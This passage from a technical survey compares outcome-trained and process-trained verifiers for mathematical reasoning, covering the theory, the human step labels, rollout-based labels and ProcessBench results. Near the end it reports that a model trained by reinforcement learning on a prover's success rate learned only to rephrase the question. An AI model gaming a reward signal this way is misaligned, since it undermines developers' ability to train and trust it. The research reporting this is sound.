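A model trained on the Q-values would choose the second method and lose a third of its possible reward. The advantages rank the two methods correctly, but the first step of the better method has an advantage of 0 and the first step of the worse one has an advantage of 1/2. Someone who judged the steps by these scores would prefer the wrong first step. Advantages are enough for choosing a policy if the training algorithm uses the whole sum, but they don't reliably show which steps are sound, or even which single step is best.

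The guarantee also assumes that the estimated advantages are accurate in every state a policy might reach. The bound on the lost reward again contains a coverage coefficient, this time for all possible policies, so it has the same problem with long texts.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows how to fit such differences without sampling continuations from each prefix, when an action always leads to the same next state. Text meets this condition, because adding a step to a prefix produces exactly one longer prefix. The algorithm fits a value function whose differences along each trajectory add up to the observed total. Its target is the value under the best possible policy, which would reveal very little about errors in reasoning. The best possible continuation of a flawed pencil trace corrects the mistake or starts again, so nearly every prefix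 has a value of 1 as long as there is room to write more.

### Learning from newly generated traces

The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie covers a fixed data set, but developers usually train reasoning models on traces the models generate during training. Chen and colleagues study the second case. Their bound on the number of episodes depends on coverability, the smallest coverage coefficient that any single data distribution could achieve against all the policies under consideration. If coverability is small and the learner's classes of reward and value functions are suitable, learning from outcomes needs at most about *H* times as many episodes as a standard algorithm with step rewards.

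However, the learner can't always fit the step rewards first and then choose its policy. In one of their examples, every episode has two steps. The learner chooses between A and B at the second step, and it considers two possible reward functions.

| Candidate rewards | First step | Second step, A | Second step, B | Total with A | Total with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
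| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the learner chooses B, both candidates predict the observed total exactly. If it adopts the false one, it ranks B above A and never tries A, the choice that would expose the mistake. The loss is only 0.01 per episode, but it never shrinks. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose fits rewards and values together and favours explanations that predict a high total. It would therefore give weight to the true candidate and try A.

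When coverability is large, step rewards can be exponentially more informative. Chen and colleagues prove this with another two-step problem, in which the learner searches for a hidden direction *v* in a space of *d* dimensions. It guesses a direction *a*, and the two steps pay

⅓ [ max(0, *a*·*v* − *b*) + *a*·*v* + 1 ] and ⅓ [ 1 − *a*·*v* ],

where *a*·*v* measures how closely the guess matches the hidden direction, and *b* is set so high that the first term is zero unless the guess is exactly right. With step rewards, the second payment tells the learner how warm each guess is, and a number of episodes that grows roughly with *d*² is enough. In the total, the two *a*·*v* terms cancel. The expected total is 2/3 for every wrong guess, so the learner can only try one direction after another, and the number of directions grows exponentially with *d*.

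The example is artificial. Its difficulty comes from a first reward and a second reward that move in opposite directions, not from long traces, since it has only two steps. The example is compatible with the positive theorem because each guess leads to its own state, which makes coverability also exponential in *d*.

### Learning from worked solutions

A separate line of theory compares how many examples a learner needs with and without intermediate steps. "Supervision" has a different meaning here, because the learner sees correct worked solutions but no judgments of faulty ones, and its task is to produce right answers.

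*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) considers a fixed rule that reads the text so far and writes the next token. The rule writes *T* tokens, and the last one is the answer. The learner knows only that the rule belongs to some class with VC dimension *D*, the measure of flexibility used in Doran and Ray's bound. If the learner sees only questions and answers, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to *DT*. If it also sees the intermediate tokens, the number grows at most in proportion to *D* log *T*. For *D* = 10 and *T* = 1,000, there is a class of rules for which any method that sees fewer than 5,000 answers can have an error rate of at least 25%.

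Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the remaining log *T*, so the number of worked solutions needed doesn't grow with their length. They also show that with answers alone, the number of examples needed can grow with length at nearly any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class of rules. In simulations, *CoT Information* (2025) found that including the intermediate steps reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000.

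The difference in computing time may matter more. In one class that Joshi and colleagues study, each function takes a weighted sum of the last *d* bits and writes 1 if the sum passes a threshold. With the intermediate bits available, a learner can find suitable weights quickly by linear programming. With answers alone, the learner still needs only a moderate number of examples, but no algorithm can learn the class in polynomial time unless some standard assumptions in cryptography are false.

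Outcome-trained verifiers fall between these two cases because they learn from full traces, many of which are wrong. Keeping only the traces with right answers and treating them as worked solutions would resemble the favourable case, but some of those traces contain errors, and the theorems assume that every trace follows the rule to be learned. The theorems also measure success by the final answer, which a model can get right without being able to find the mistake in someone else's solution.

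### What step labels would buy

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study how to learn a verifier from traces labelled with the position of the first faulty step, if there is one. As on *ProcessBench*, the verifier has to find that exact position, or accept the trace if no step is faulty.

With such labels, learning is cheap. If one of *N* candidate verifiers is perfect, the learner can pick any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training set, and

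(1/ε)(ln *N* + ln(1/δ))

traces are enough for an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, a 5% error rate and 95% confidence, this is about 340 traces. The proof is short. A candidate with an error rate above ε has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of surviving *n* traces, and with enough traces it is unlikely that any of the *N* candidates survives by luck.

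If the labels showed only whether each trace contained an error, the same argument would work for that yes-or-no question, but it would not guarantee anything about the error's position. A final-answer label is even weaker, because a trace with an error can still reach the correct answer.

Balcan and colleagues also describe a way to get step labels without anyone marking errors. If a problem has only a few correct solutions and the training set lists all of them, the first departure from those solutions is the first error. The learner can then generate its own negative examples, and the resulting verifier works on any trace for most new problems, including traces written to fool it. But most problems have many correct solutions. If the training set contains only one randomly chosen solution per problem, a verifier that must never accept a faulty trace may need a number of examples proportional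 to *N* rather than log *N*. With a million candidates, that could mean about a million examples instead of hundreds.

The guarantee above holds only for traces from the same source as the training set. A model that is told which step a verifier rejected will rewrite that step and try again, and the new traces may be unlike any in the training data. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the verifier keep learning while the model responds to its verdicts, again with the position of the first error as feedback. The paper constructs a case in which a verifier trained only on recorded exchanges between the model and an expert accepts faulty steps more often, by a factor proportional to the VC dimension, than one trained on the model's responses to its own verdicts. In that case, when the verifier wrongly rejects one sound step, the model goes on to write a kind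 of text that the recordings almost never contain, and the faulty step appears in that text.

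## Comparisons of outcome-trained verifiers with human step labels

Comparing a verifier's step scores with human judgments of the same steps is the most direct way to find out whether training on outcome labels taught it validity, success probability or a shortcut, which theory alone cannot determine.

The strongest early evidence for recovery comes from Uesato and colleagues, who used a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They trained an ORM on 96 sampled solutions per problem and tested it on 162 traces (913 steps) in which human annotators had marked the first major mistake. The ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels on 85% of the steps and with the outcome labels on 77%, even though it was trained on outcome labels.

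The eight-point gap comes entirely from steps on which the two labels differ, since on any other step the ORM agrees with both or with neither. Most of these contested steps are probably sound steps in traces that go wrong later. If *d* is their share of all steps, the two agreement rates satisfy

0.85 + 0.77 ≤ *d* + 2(1 − *d*),

because a contested step counts towards exactly one of the rates and any other step towards both at most. So *d* is at most 0.38, and the gap of 0.08 then means that the ORM sided with the human label on at least 60% of the contested steps.

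Uesato and colleagues suspect that an ORM can learn to recognise correct steps more easily than it can learn to check the answer by working it out internally. They warn that the effect may be specific to the domain. It may depend on how much the written steps help the model find the answer, and on how rarely faulty steps in mathematics lead to the right answer.

### What average agreement can hide

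An agreement rate means little without the base rate. In PRM800K, the set of human step labels for MATH problems, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. A verifier that had learned nothing and accepted every step would agree with 73% of the step labels and roughly 14% of the outcome labels.

The same uninformative strategy would produce the GSM8K figures if 85% of the steps were valid and 77% of them belonged to traces with right answers. That is unlikely if the validation traces, like the PRM's training traces, came from problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, because right answers would then be in the minority.

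A verifier that estimates success probability can also agree better with step labels than with outcome labels. Suppose that a valid prefix leads to the right answer 70% of the time. The ideal ORM score is then 0.7, which counts as a prediction of "correct". This prediction matches the step label in every trace but the outcome label in only 70%. On problems that the model usually fails, the ideal score would be below one half, but a verifier has to estimate a new problem's difficulty from similar ones and may well score the prefix too high. The 85% figure therefore doesn't show whether the ORM judged if the steps were correct or estimated the chance of reaching the right answer.

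The last step of each trace gives a cleaner comparison, because nothing is left to predict. The two labels differ there only if the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM still agreed more with the human labels than with the outcome labels, which suggests that it responded to the reasoning as well as the answer. But few traces test this, fewer than 20 of the 162 if flawed reasoning was as common as in the right answers that the same model gave by majority vote (11.4%).

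Average agreement also counts correct labels on steps that are easy to judge because they are far from the mistake. At 85% agreement, the ORM's labels differed from the annotators' on about 137 steps. In an extreme case, a verifier could flag the error one step late in each of 137 flawed traces and make no other mistakes. It would have the same agreement rate but would not locate the first error in any of those traces, so its ProcessBench F1 could be zero.

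### Choosing among traces with the same answer

A second result from the same experiments, about trace error, is harder to dismiss. Uesato and colleagues used their verifiers to choose one of 96 sampled solutions to each test problem. For each method, they had people read 200 of the chosen solutions that had correct answers. The trace error is the share of these with at least one faulty step.

| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Trace error | Range across raters |
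| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |

Majority voting picks the most common answer, then a random trace that reaches it. With a verifier, the answer is picked by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores, then the highest-scoring trace that reaches it is selected. All the candidates in the second step have the same answer, so a verifier that only checked answers would do no better than picking a trace at random. The ORM's scores must have depended on something in the text that correlates with sound reasoning, though this could be a surface feature such as clear wording.

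The raters often disagreed about which traces were flawed. The low end of each range counts only errors that both raters marked, and the high end counts errors that either marked. The ORM does better than majority voting at both ends. It does worse than the PRM by about two traces in 200, which is far too few to rank the two.

Uesato and colleagues also started the PRM from the trained ORM and fine-tuned it with a low learning rate, because they had human labels for only 1,560 solutions. The near tie shows that this small amount of step supervision added little to the ORM, but not what a larger amount would add.

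The ORM also did not learn from outcome labels alone. It started from a model fine-tuned on GSM8K's human-written solutions, and it ranked traces from that same model. Uesato and colleagues also trained a solver by reinforcement learning on final answers, using no human-written solutions except five examples in a prompt. When an ORM chose among this solver's traces, the trace error was 12.4%. Part of the difference between the two setups may be due to the solver, which produced more flawed traces even before the ORM chose among them.

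### Human labels at a larger scale

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on the harder MATH problems with far more human labels. The training set of their PRM800K dataset covers about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, nearly fifty times as many solutions as the earlier PRM had. They mostly showed annotators wrong-answer solutions that their current best PRM rated highly, since a wrong answer meant the PRM had missed a mistake. They retrained the PRM as labels came in.

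"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained an outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM) from GPT-4 and used each to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, while the ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the pool grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scored above the correct ones.

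The pattern was similar on recent exam questions that were not in the models' training data. The PRM's choices were right on 72.9% of them, the ORM's on 63.8% and majority voting's on 61.3%. The ORM's small overall lead over majority voting came from one set of competition problems. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three Advanced Placement subjects, including calculus, where it scored 68.9% and majority voting scored 80.0%.

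This conflicts with the GSM8K result less than it seems. Lightman and colleagues found in their own experiments that a small amount of process supervision gave similar accuracy to a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. Process supervision outperformed outcome supervision when there were more step labels.

However, the two large verifiers were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large and was sampled uniformly, while the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. The difference in accuracy could reflect the choice of solutions as well as the kind of label.

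### Coarse labels and wrong labels

Final-answer labels do not show where a trace goes wrong, and they mark a trace with flawed reasoning as correct if it happens to reach the right answer. Lightman and colleagues separated the effects of these two defects by using their large PRM in place of human annotators. They trained small verifiers on the same traces, up to 200 per problem, and varied only the labels. The table shows the labels for three four-step traces, assuming the large PRM detects any error.

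| Trace | Final-answer check | Outcome label from large PRM | Step labels from large PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Error at step 3, right answer | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Error at step 3, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The large PRM gives a solution an outcome label of 1 only if it accepts every step. It treats a step as wrong if it assigns a negative label a probability above 20%. Comparing the first two kinds of label shows the effect of wrong labels, and comparing the last two shows the effect of coarse ones.

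Both defects mattered when the small verifiers chose among 500 solutions. Verifiers trained on outcome labels from the large PRM did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks, even though the test counted only final answers. Verifiers trained on step labels did better than both at every training set size.

The large PRM's outcome labels satisfy the standard assumption of multiple instance learning by construction, since a trace is labeled wrong exactly when it contains a step that the large PRM rejects. Ordinary ORM training on these labels still did worse than training on the large PRM's step labels. Removing the lucky successes from the data would therefore not be enough by itself to match step supervision, at least with the usual loss and up to 200 traces per problem. A loss designed to locate errors, such as the one with softmax-weighted pooling, might do better on the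 same labels.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the difficulty of finding where a failed solution went wrong. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so a negative outcome label adds little information. If 95% of solutions fail, an outcome label carries 0.29 bits of information on average. Learning which of ten steps contains the first error can add up to 3.3 bits for each failed solution.

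### Drops in confidence

Later methods try to extract better step labels from an ORM's scores. AutoPSV, by Lu and colleagues, looks for the first step with a sharp relative drop in score. It labels that step and all later steps as wrong and the remaining steps as correct, then continues training the ORM on these labels.

This rule can miss an error when the verifier's score falls gradually. If the scores after four successive steps are 0.90, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20, the relative changes are −0.33, −0.42 and −0.43. None reaches −0.5, so AutoPSV labels every step as correct, even though the score has fallen by more than three quarters.

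The published evidence that these drops mark errors comes from the test on calculation errors, which a calculator could also find. That test did not cover misread questions, unjustified assumptions or valid calculations used for the wrong purpose.

The extra training improved reranking a little. When a verifier chose among five GSM8K solutions from Mixtral, an open language model, accuracy rose from 74.9% with the original ORM to 76.0% with AutoPSV. For solutions from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose from 84.9% to 85.2%. Lu and colleagues also trained a new verifier on the derived step labels alone. On the Mixtral solutions, it reached 71.4%, slightly worse than the 74.1% of the ORM that had produced the labels.

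That is roughly what one would expect, because the derived labels are a function of the ORM's scores and so can't contain information about the steps that the ORM lacks. They can still be useful on new problems without known answers. Adding 7,000 such problems raised the accuracy on the Mixtral solutions to 78.2%.

### Implicit process rewards

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtain step scores in a different way. Instead of adding a scoring layer to a language model, they use the probabilities that the model assigns to text. The score of a complete trace *y* is

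*r*(*y*) = β log [ π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ],

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, usually the same model before training, and β is a constant. Training on outcome labels raises this score for traces with right answers and lowers it for the others, so π comes to favour text that looks like a successful solution.

A language model's probability for a trace is the product of its probabilities for the successive steps. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the trace score is the sum of the step scores. Suppose that β is 1 and that the trained model gives the four steps of the pencil trace 1.1, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.9 times the probability that the reference model gives them. The step scores are the logarithms of these ratios, 0.10, 0.18, −1.61 and −0.11. They add up to the trace score, −1.44, and the low score at step 3 points to the error.

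Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum of the scores up to any point summarises what may follow. For a prefix *x*, that sum is

*q*(*x*) = β log E[ exp(*r*(*y*)/β) ],

where the average is over complete traces *y* that the reference model would write from *x*. The proof is short. With β cancelled, the quantity being averaged is π(*y*)/π₀(*y*). Averaging it over the reference model's continuations leaves π(*x*)/π₀(*x*) multiplied by the total probability that π gives to all continuations of *x*, which is 1.

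This identity shows only that the score of a prefix is a kind of average of the scores of the traces that could follow it. It holds for any two language models, including untrained ones, so it does not show that the step scores are accurate. If training makes the trace scores track right answers, the prefix scores will track the chance of reaching a right answer. The target is again a form of success probability, so a repairable error lowers the score only slightly.

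The identity also makes it harder to choose a cut-off. At any point in a trace, the next steps that the reference model might write have an average score of zero or less, even if they are all sound. A step's score therefore measures how it compares with the alternatives at that point, and a cut-off that suits one problem may reject good steps on another.

Jia and colleagues object that adding up the scores gives every step equal credit for the outcome. The loss depends only on the sum, so its derivative is the same with respect to each step's score. On the pencil trace, training lowers the scores of the two sound steps as much as the score of the wrong division. Only other traces, in which the same or similar steps lead to right answers, can raise the sound steps' scores again.

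Yuan and colleagues tested the implicit method by using it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions that each of three language models generated for MATH problems. Averaged over the nine settings, their best version reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for their implementation of AutoPSV. Math-Shepherd, which estimates step labels by sampling continuations, reached 47.8% and needed about 39 times as much computation as one version of the implicit method. Further training on the Math-Shepherd step labels brought no consistent gain, though Yuan and colleagues caution that those labels are noisy.

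One control experiment makes these numbers weaker evidence about steps. Using an ordinary instruction-tuned model's own probabilities as scores, with no verifier training, gave 45.8%. That matches AutoPSV and covers most of the gap between 39.1%, the three models' average without any selection, and the best result.

### Error location on ProcessBench

In 2026, Fan and colleagues retrained both methods from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, as baselines for a verifier that writes out its reasoning. The table gives the ProcessBench F1 scores after training on 3,200 and on 197,000 outcome-labelled traces.

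| Method | Traces | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPSV | 3,200 | 39.0 | 33.4 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 28.6 |
| AutoPSV | 197,000 | 63.6 | 48.4 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 45.3 |
| Implicit | 3,200 | 52.6 | 30.8 | 9.1 | 14.4 | 26.7 |
| Implicit | 197,000 | 56.8 | 44.8 | 30.3 | 34.0 | 41.5 |

The outcome-trained verifiers do locate some errors, since their scores are well above zero, and about sixty times as much data improved both methods by around 15 points. But the same Qwen model scored 47.5 with no training when Fan and colleagues prompted it to output the labels directly. At these data sizes, neither method made the model better at finding errors than it already was when prompted.

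Both methods did much worse on Olympiad problems than on GSM8K, as one would expect if their verifiers estimate success probability. But this is weak evidence that they do, because errors in hard mathematics are probably just harder to find. A larger Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels also fell from 68.2 on GSM8K to 44.3 on Omni-MATH.

Published scores for the implicit method vary widely. EurusPRM, an earlier verifier of this type, averages 34.5 after its first stage of training and 46.6 after its second. Only the first score tests outcome supervision, because the second stage also uses step labels from a stronger model. EurusPRM's underlying model and training traces also differ from those in the table, which shows how much the number of traces affects scores.

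Results also vary with the cut-off. An implicit step score has no natural cut-off, unlike a probability, which can be split at one half, so the evaluator has to choose one using traces with human labels. Zheng and colleagues used the GSM8K part of ProcessBench for this, whereas Jia and colleagues used the MATH part. The same verifier can therefore get different scores on the same traces. Both approaches also use some human step labels, though only to set a single number.

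### Why good reranking does not show good error location

Methods can rank in opposite orders when tested on choosing solutions and on locating errors. The implicit method beat AutoPSV by almost five points when Yuan and colleagues used both to choose solutions, but AutoPSV led by about four points at locating errors in the larger of the two ProcessBench comparisons. Differences in models and data may have contributed to this reversal. Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal when they trained PRMs from the same base model on step labels from several sources.

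| Source of step labels | Accuracy, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled continuations, new data | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model's judgments | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Sampled continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The verifiers in the first three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. At choosing solutions, all four verifiers score within two points of one another, and none beats a majority vote, which scored 66.2. Their F1 scores span almost 28 points.

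Part of the reason is that testing verifiers on choosing solutions rewards those that tolerate bad reasoning. Suppose that three of eight solutions reach the right answer, each through a faulty step, and the other five are wrong. A verifier that judged every step correctly would reject all eight and have no basis for choosing among them. One that ignored the steps but recognised the right answer would pick one of the three, which would count as a success. Such cases are common on hard problems, where many right answers rest on faulty steps.

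A verifier can also rank solutions mostly by their endings. Zhang and colleagues examined which step of each solution got the lowest score from several published PRMs. For EurusPRM and some others, it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Since the lowest step score is often used as the score for the whole solution, these verifiers were in many cases scoring solutions by their answers.

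Fan and colleagues compared the implicit method with SCAN, a verifier trained on step labels from sampled continuations, using the same base model. The implicit method with 197,000 traces chose the right one of eight solutions 68.8% of the time, and SCAN did so 69.2% of the time. On ProcessBench, however, SCAN scored 61.7 and the implicit method 41.5.

The same limitation applies to the MATH experiments of Lightman and colleagues. They scored each solution by the ORM's prediction at the last token and counted right answers. The results show that step labels produce a better selector, but they don't measure how well the ORM's earlier scores tracked the validity of the steps. The GSM8K study is small but more informative on that point, because people read the steps.

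## Step labels estimated by sampling continuations

In ordinary outcome data, a long prefix usually appears in only one trace, with one label. If developers can run a model again from that prefix, they can estimate its success probability directly. They sample several continuations, or rollouts, check the final answers, and label the prefix's last step according to how many are right. *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to train PRMs without human step labels.

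The model that writes the rollouts, called the completer, can be different from the one that wrote the trace. A soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, while a hard label is 1 if any rollout does and 0 otherwise. For the pencil trace, eight rollouts from each unfinished prefix might give the following labels.

| Prefix ends at | Rollouts that reach 10 | Soft label | Hard label |
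| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 3 (42 ÷ 6 = 8) | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Step 4 | none (answer already wrong) | 0 | 0 |

One rollout happened to correct the division, so the hard labels put the first error at step 4 instead of step 3.

The PRM then learns to predict these labels as it would human labels. Math-Shepherd used eight rollouts per step from a 7-billion-parameter completer and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. When the PRM chose among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it picked a correct one for 44.5% of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM.

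The method checks only final answers, but it can restart the model from any prefix, so it collects data that a fixed set of traces does not contain. This data can settle cases that are otherwise unidentifiable. In the earlier example, a model converts angles to radians only when it is about to use a wrong formula, so every trace with the conversion fails. If a developer restarts the model after the conversion and some rollouts use the right formula and succeed, the conversion was harmless. But if the completer always uses the wrong formula, the conversion still looks like an error.

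Restarting is easy for written mathematics. It may be impossible for a task that changes the world along the way, such as a negotiation.

### The cost of rollouts

If a prefix has success probability *s*, then *n* independent rollouts all fail with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success therefore requires

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *s*),

which is about 3/*s* when *s* is small.

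| Success probability of a valid prefix | Rollouts needed | Chance that eight rollouts all fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 29 | 43% |
| 2% | 149 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99% |

For a ten-step trace, 149 rollouts from each of the nine unfinished prefixes come to 1,341.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, use fewer rollouts by searching for the first error instead of sampling from every prefix. Their method, OmegaPRM, starts with a trace that has a wrong answer and samples eight rollouts from its midpoint. If any of them reaches the right answer, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If all of them fail, it searches the first half. It keeps halving the remaining section until only one step is left. For a trace of 16 steps, this takes four rounds and 32 rollouts,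 compared with 120 for sampling from every unfinished prefix. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) chooses the starting point according to the problem's difficulty, which in its worked example reduces three rounds to two.

OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and searches the failed ones for errors. It favours failed rollouts that began from prefixes with a high success rate, since the model should have been able to avoid those mistakes. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 by sampling from every prefix. Bisection alone reduces the sampling only about fourfold on a 16-step trace, so most of this 75-fold gain probably comes from reusing rollouts. Many of the labels come from traces that share their early steps, so they are less informative than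 the same number of labels from unrelated traces.

A misleading result does more damage in a bisection. Suppose the first error is at step 12 of 16, and the valid prefix ending at step 8 succeeds 10% of the time. There is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts from step 8 fail, and the search then moves to the first eight steps, which contain no error. Sampling from every prefix could reveal the problem, because a success from step 10 would show that the right answer was still reachable at step 8. Luo and colleagues try to reduce such mistakes by leaving out questions that are too hard or too easy for the model, but this removes the hardest problems from the training set.

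With a fixed sampling budget, developers must also choose between more traces and more rollouts per prefix. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) found that more traces worked better when the budget was small, and more rollouts per prefix worked better when it was large.

### Errors that remain with more rollouts

A valid step can get a label of 0 because the completer is too weak to finish the problem, and a flawed step can get a label of 1 because the completer fixes the mistake. With hard labels, extra rollouts make incorrect 0s rarer and incorrect 1s more common. The table uses assumed success rates of 2% for a valid prefix on a hard problem and 5% for a flawed prefix on an easier one.

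| Rollouts per prefix | Chance of marking the valid prefix wrong | Chance of marking the flawed prefix correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 85% | 34% |
| 32 | 52% | 81% |
| 149 | 5% | over 99.9% |

With unlimited rollouts, every prefix that has any chance of success gets a hard label of 1. Soft labels converge to the success probabilities, here 0.02 for the valid prefix and 0.05 for the flawed one, so the flawed prefix ranks higher. More rollouts remove sampling error, but not the error from using success probability in place of validity. A stronger completer doesn't remove that error either, because it also repairs more mistakes.

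Math-Shepherd reports signs of this in a comparison of its labels with human judgments of 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer matched the human labels 86% of the time with four rollouts, but agreement fell with more rollouts. The paper attributes the decline to flawed steps that received positive labels. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew, which is plausible for GSM8K because flawed prefixes there rarely lead to a right answer.

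The 86% figure is probably too high for other problems, because the completer had trained on the questions these steps came from. The labels were clearly worse when the team removed those questions from the completer's training data. The figure also comes from only 160 steps, so its margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

On the harder problems of PRM800K, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* found that sampled labels correlated poorly with human labels at every sampling budget and model strength tested. Hard labels from seven Qwen completers matched the human labels on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. The largest completer, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. In PRM800K as a whole, 73.1% of steps are correct. If the test subset has the same share, marking every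 step correct would have matched the human labels more often than any completer did.

### Verifiers trained on sampled labels

A verifier can be more accurate than its training labels, because random mistakes partly cancel across many similar steps. But when Zhang and colleagues compared sources of step labels, verifiers trained on sampled labels had a much lower average F1 on ProcessBench than those trained on human labels.

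| Source of step labels | GSM8K F1 | OlympiadBench F1 | Errors located, OlympiadBench | Error-free traces passed, OlympiadBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled, new data | 74.0 | 19.4 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Sampled, Math-Shepherd data | 62.5 | 13.7 | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Language model's judgments | 60.9 | 39.4 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Human, PRM800K | 68.2 | 50.7 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

Training on sampled labels gave the best result on GSM8K but poor results on Olympiad problems. The verifier trained on the new sampled data rejected more than half of the error-free Olympiad traces, as one would expect if many valid steps on hard problems had been marked wrong. However, the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted nearly all of these traces and missed most of the errors in the others. The two data sets differ in their traces and completers, so it's hard to say which kind of label error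 caused each result.

The cleanest comparison in the table is between the new sampled labels and the language model's judgments, because only these two cover the same 860,000 traces. The judgments gave better results, but much of their lead may come from the mathematical knowledge of the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model. The human labels cover fewer traces, all from a different source, yet they gave the best results on everything except GSM8K.

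Traces that reach the right answer through a faulty step are an especially hard test for labels derived from outcomes. Of the 259 such traces in the Omni-MATH subset, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in about 3, and the PRM trained on human labels found it in about 73.

### Labelling steps by progress

Setlur and colleagues label each step with its advantage, which is how much the step changes the success rate. They estimate this change with a separate model, which they call the prover, because adding the advantages of the model they are trying to improve to the outcome reward would lead to the same training updates as the outcome reward alone.

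The choice of prover matters a great deal. A very weak prover fails from nearly every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from nearly every prefix, so in both cases most steps appear to change nothing. One way to make a stronger prover is to sample *K* solutions from the original model and keep the best. If the selection is perfect and the original model succeeds with probability *q*, this prover succeeds with probability

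1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*.

Suppose that *q* is 0.1 after one step and 0.3 after another. The gap between the two steps is 0.20 for the original model, 0.42 with *K* = 4 and only 0.03 with *K* = 32. In experiments that used the scores to guide a search, a prover with *K* = 4 worked better than provers with *K* = 2 or *K* = 32. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter version than the larger model itself.

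These labels need many rollouts because each one is the difference between two estimates. With eight rollouts from each prefix and success probabilities near one half, the standard error of the difference is 0.25, so a real drop of 0.2 would often go undetected. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 200 rollouts per prefix.

Search guided by progress was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions. This is good evidence that progress helps a model find answers, but not much evidence about whether the labels identify errors. Setlur and colleagues explicitly reject mathematical correctness as the main target, since a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover the answer. They argue for rewarding changes in the success rate because using the rate itself can reward steps that achieve nothing. When they trained a model by reinforcement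 learning on the success rate under a strong prover, it learned only to rephrase the question.

### Repairing noisy labels

Jia and colleagues compared several rollout-based methods by training verifiers from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Subset | Math-Shepherd | SCAN | OmegaPRM | PQM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 59.2 | 60.6 | 44.8 | 55.7 |
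| MATH | 31.1 | 33.9 | 37.1 | 43.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 12.7 | 15.0 | 22.9 | 28.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 8.1 | 6.8 | 18.4 | 24.5 |
| Average | 27.8 | 29.1 | 30.8 | 38.1 |

SCAN corrects sampled labels using the confidence of the model that generated the data. It improved the average by only 1.3 points here but scored 61.7 in the comparison by Fan and colleagues, so its performance depends heavily on the base model and data. Confidence may help identify unlucky samples, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes confidently in every rollout.

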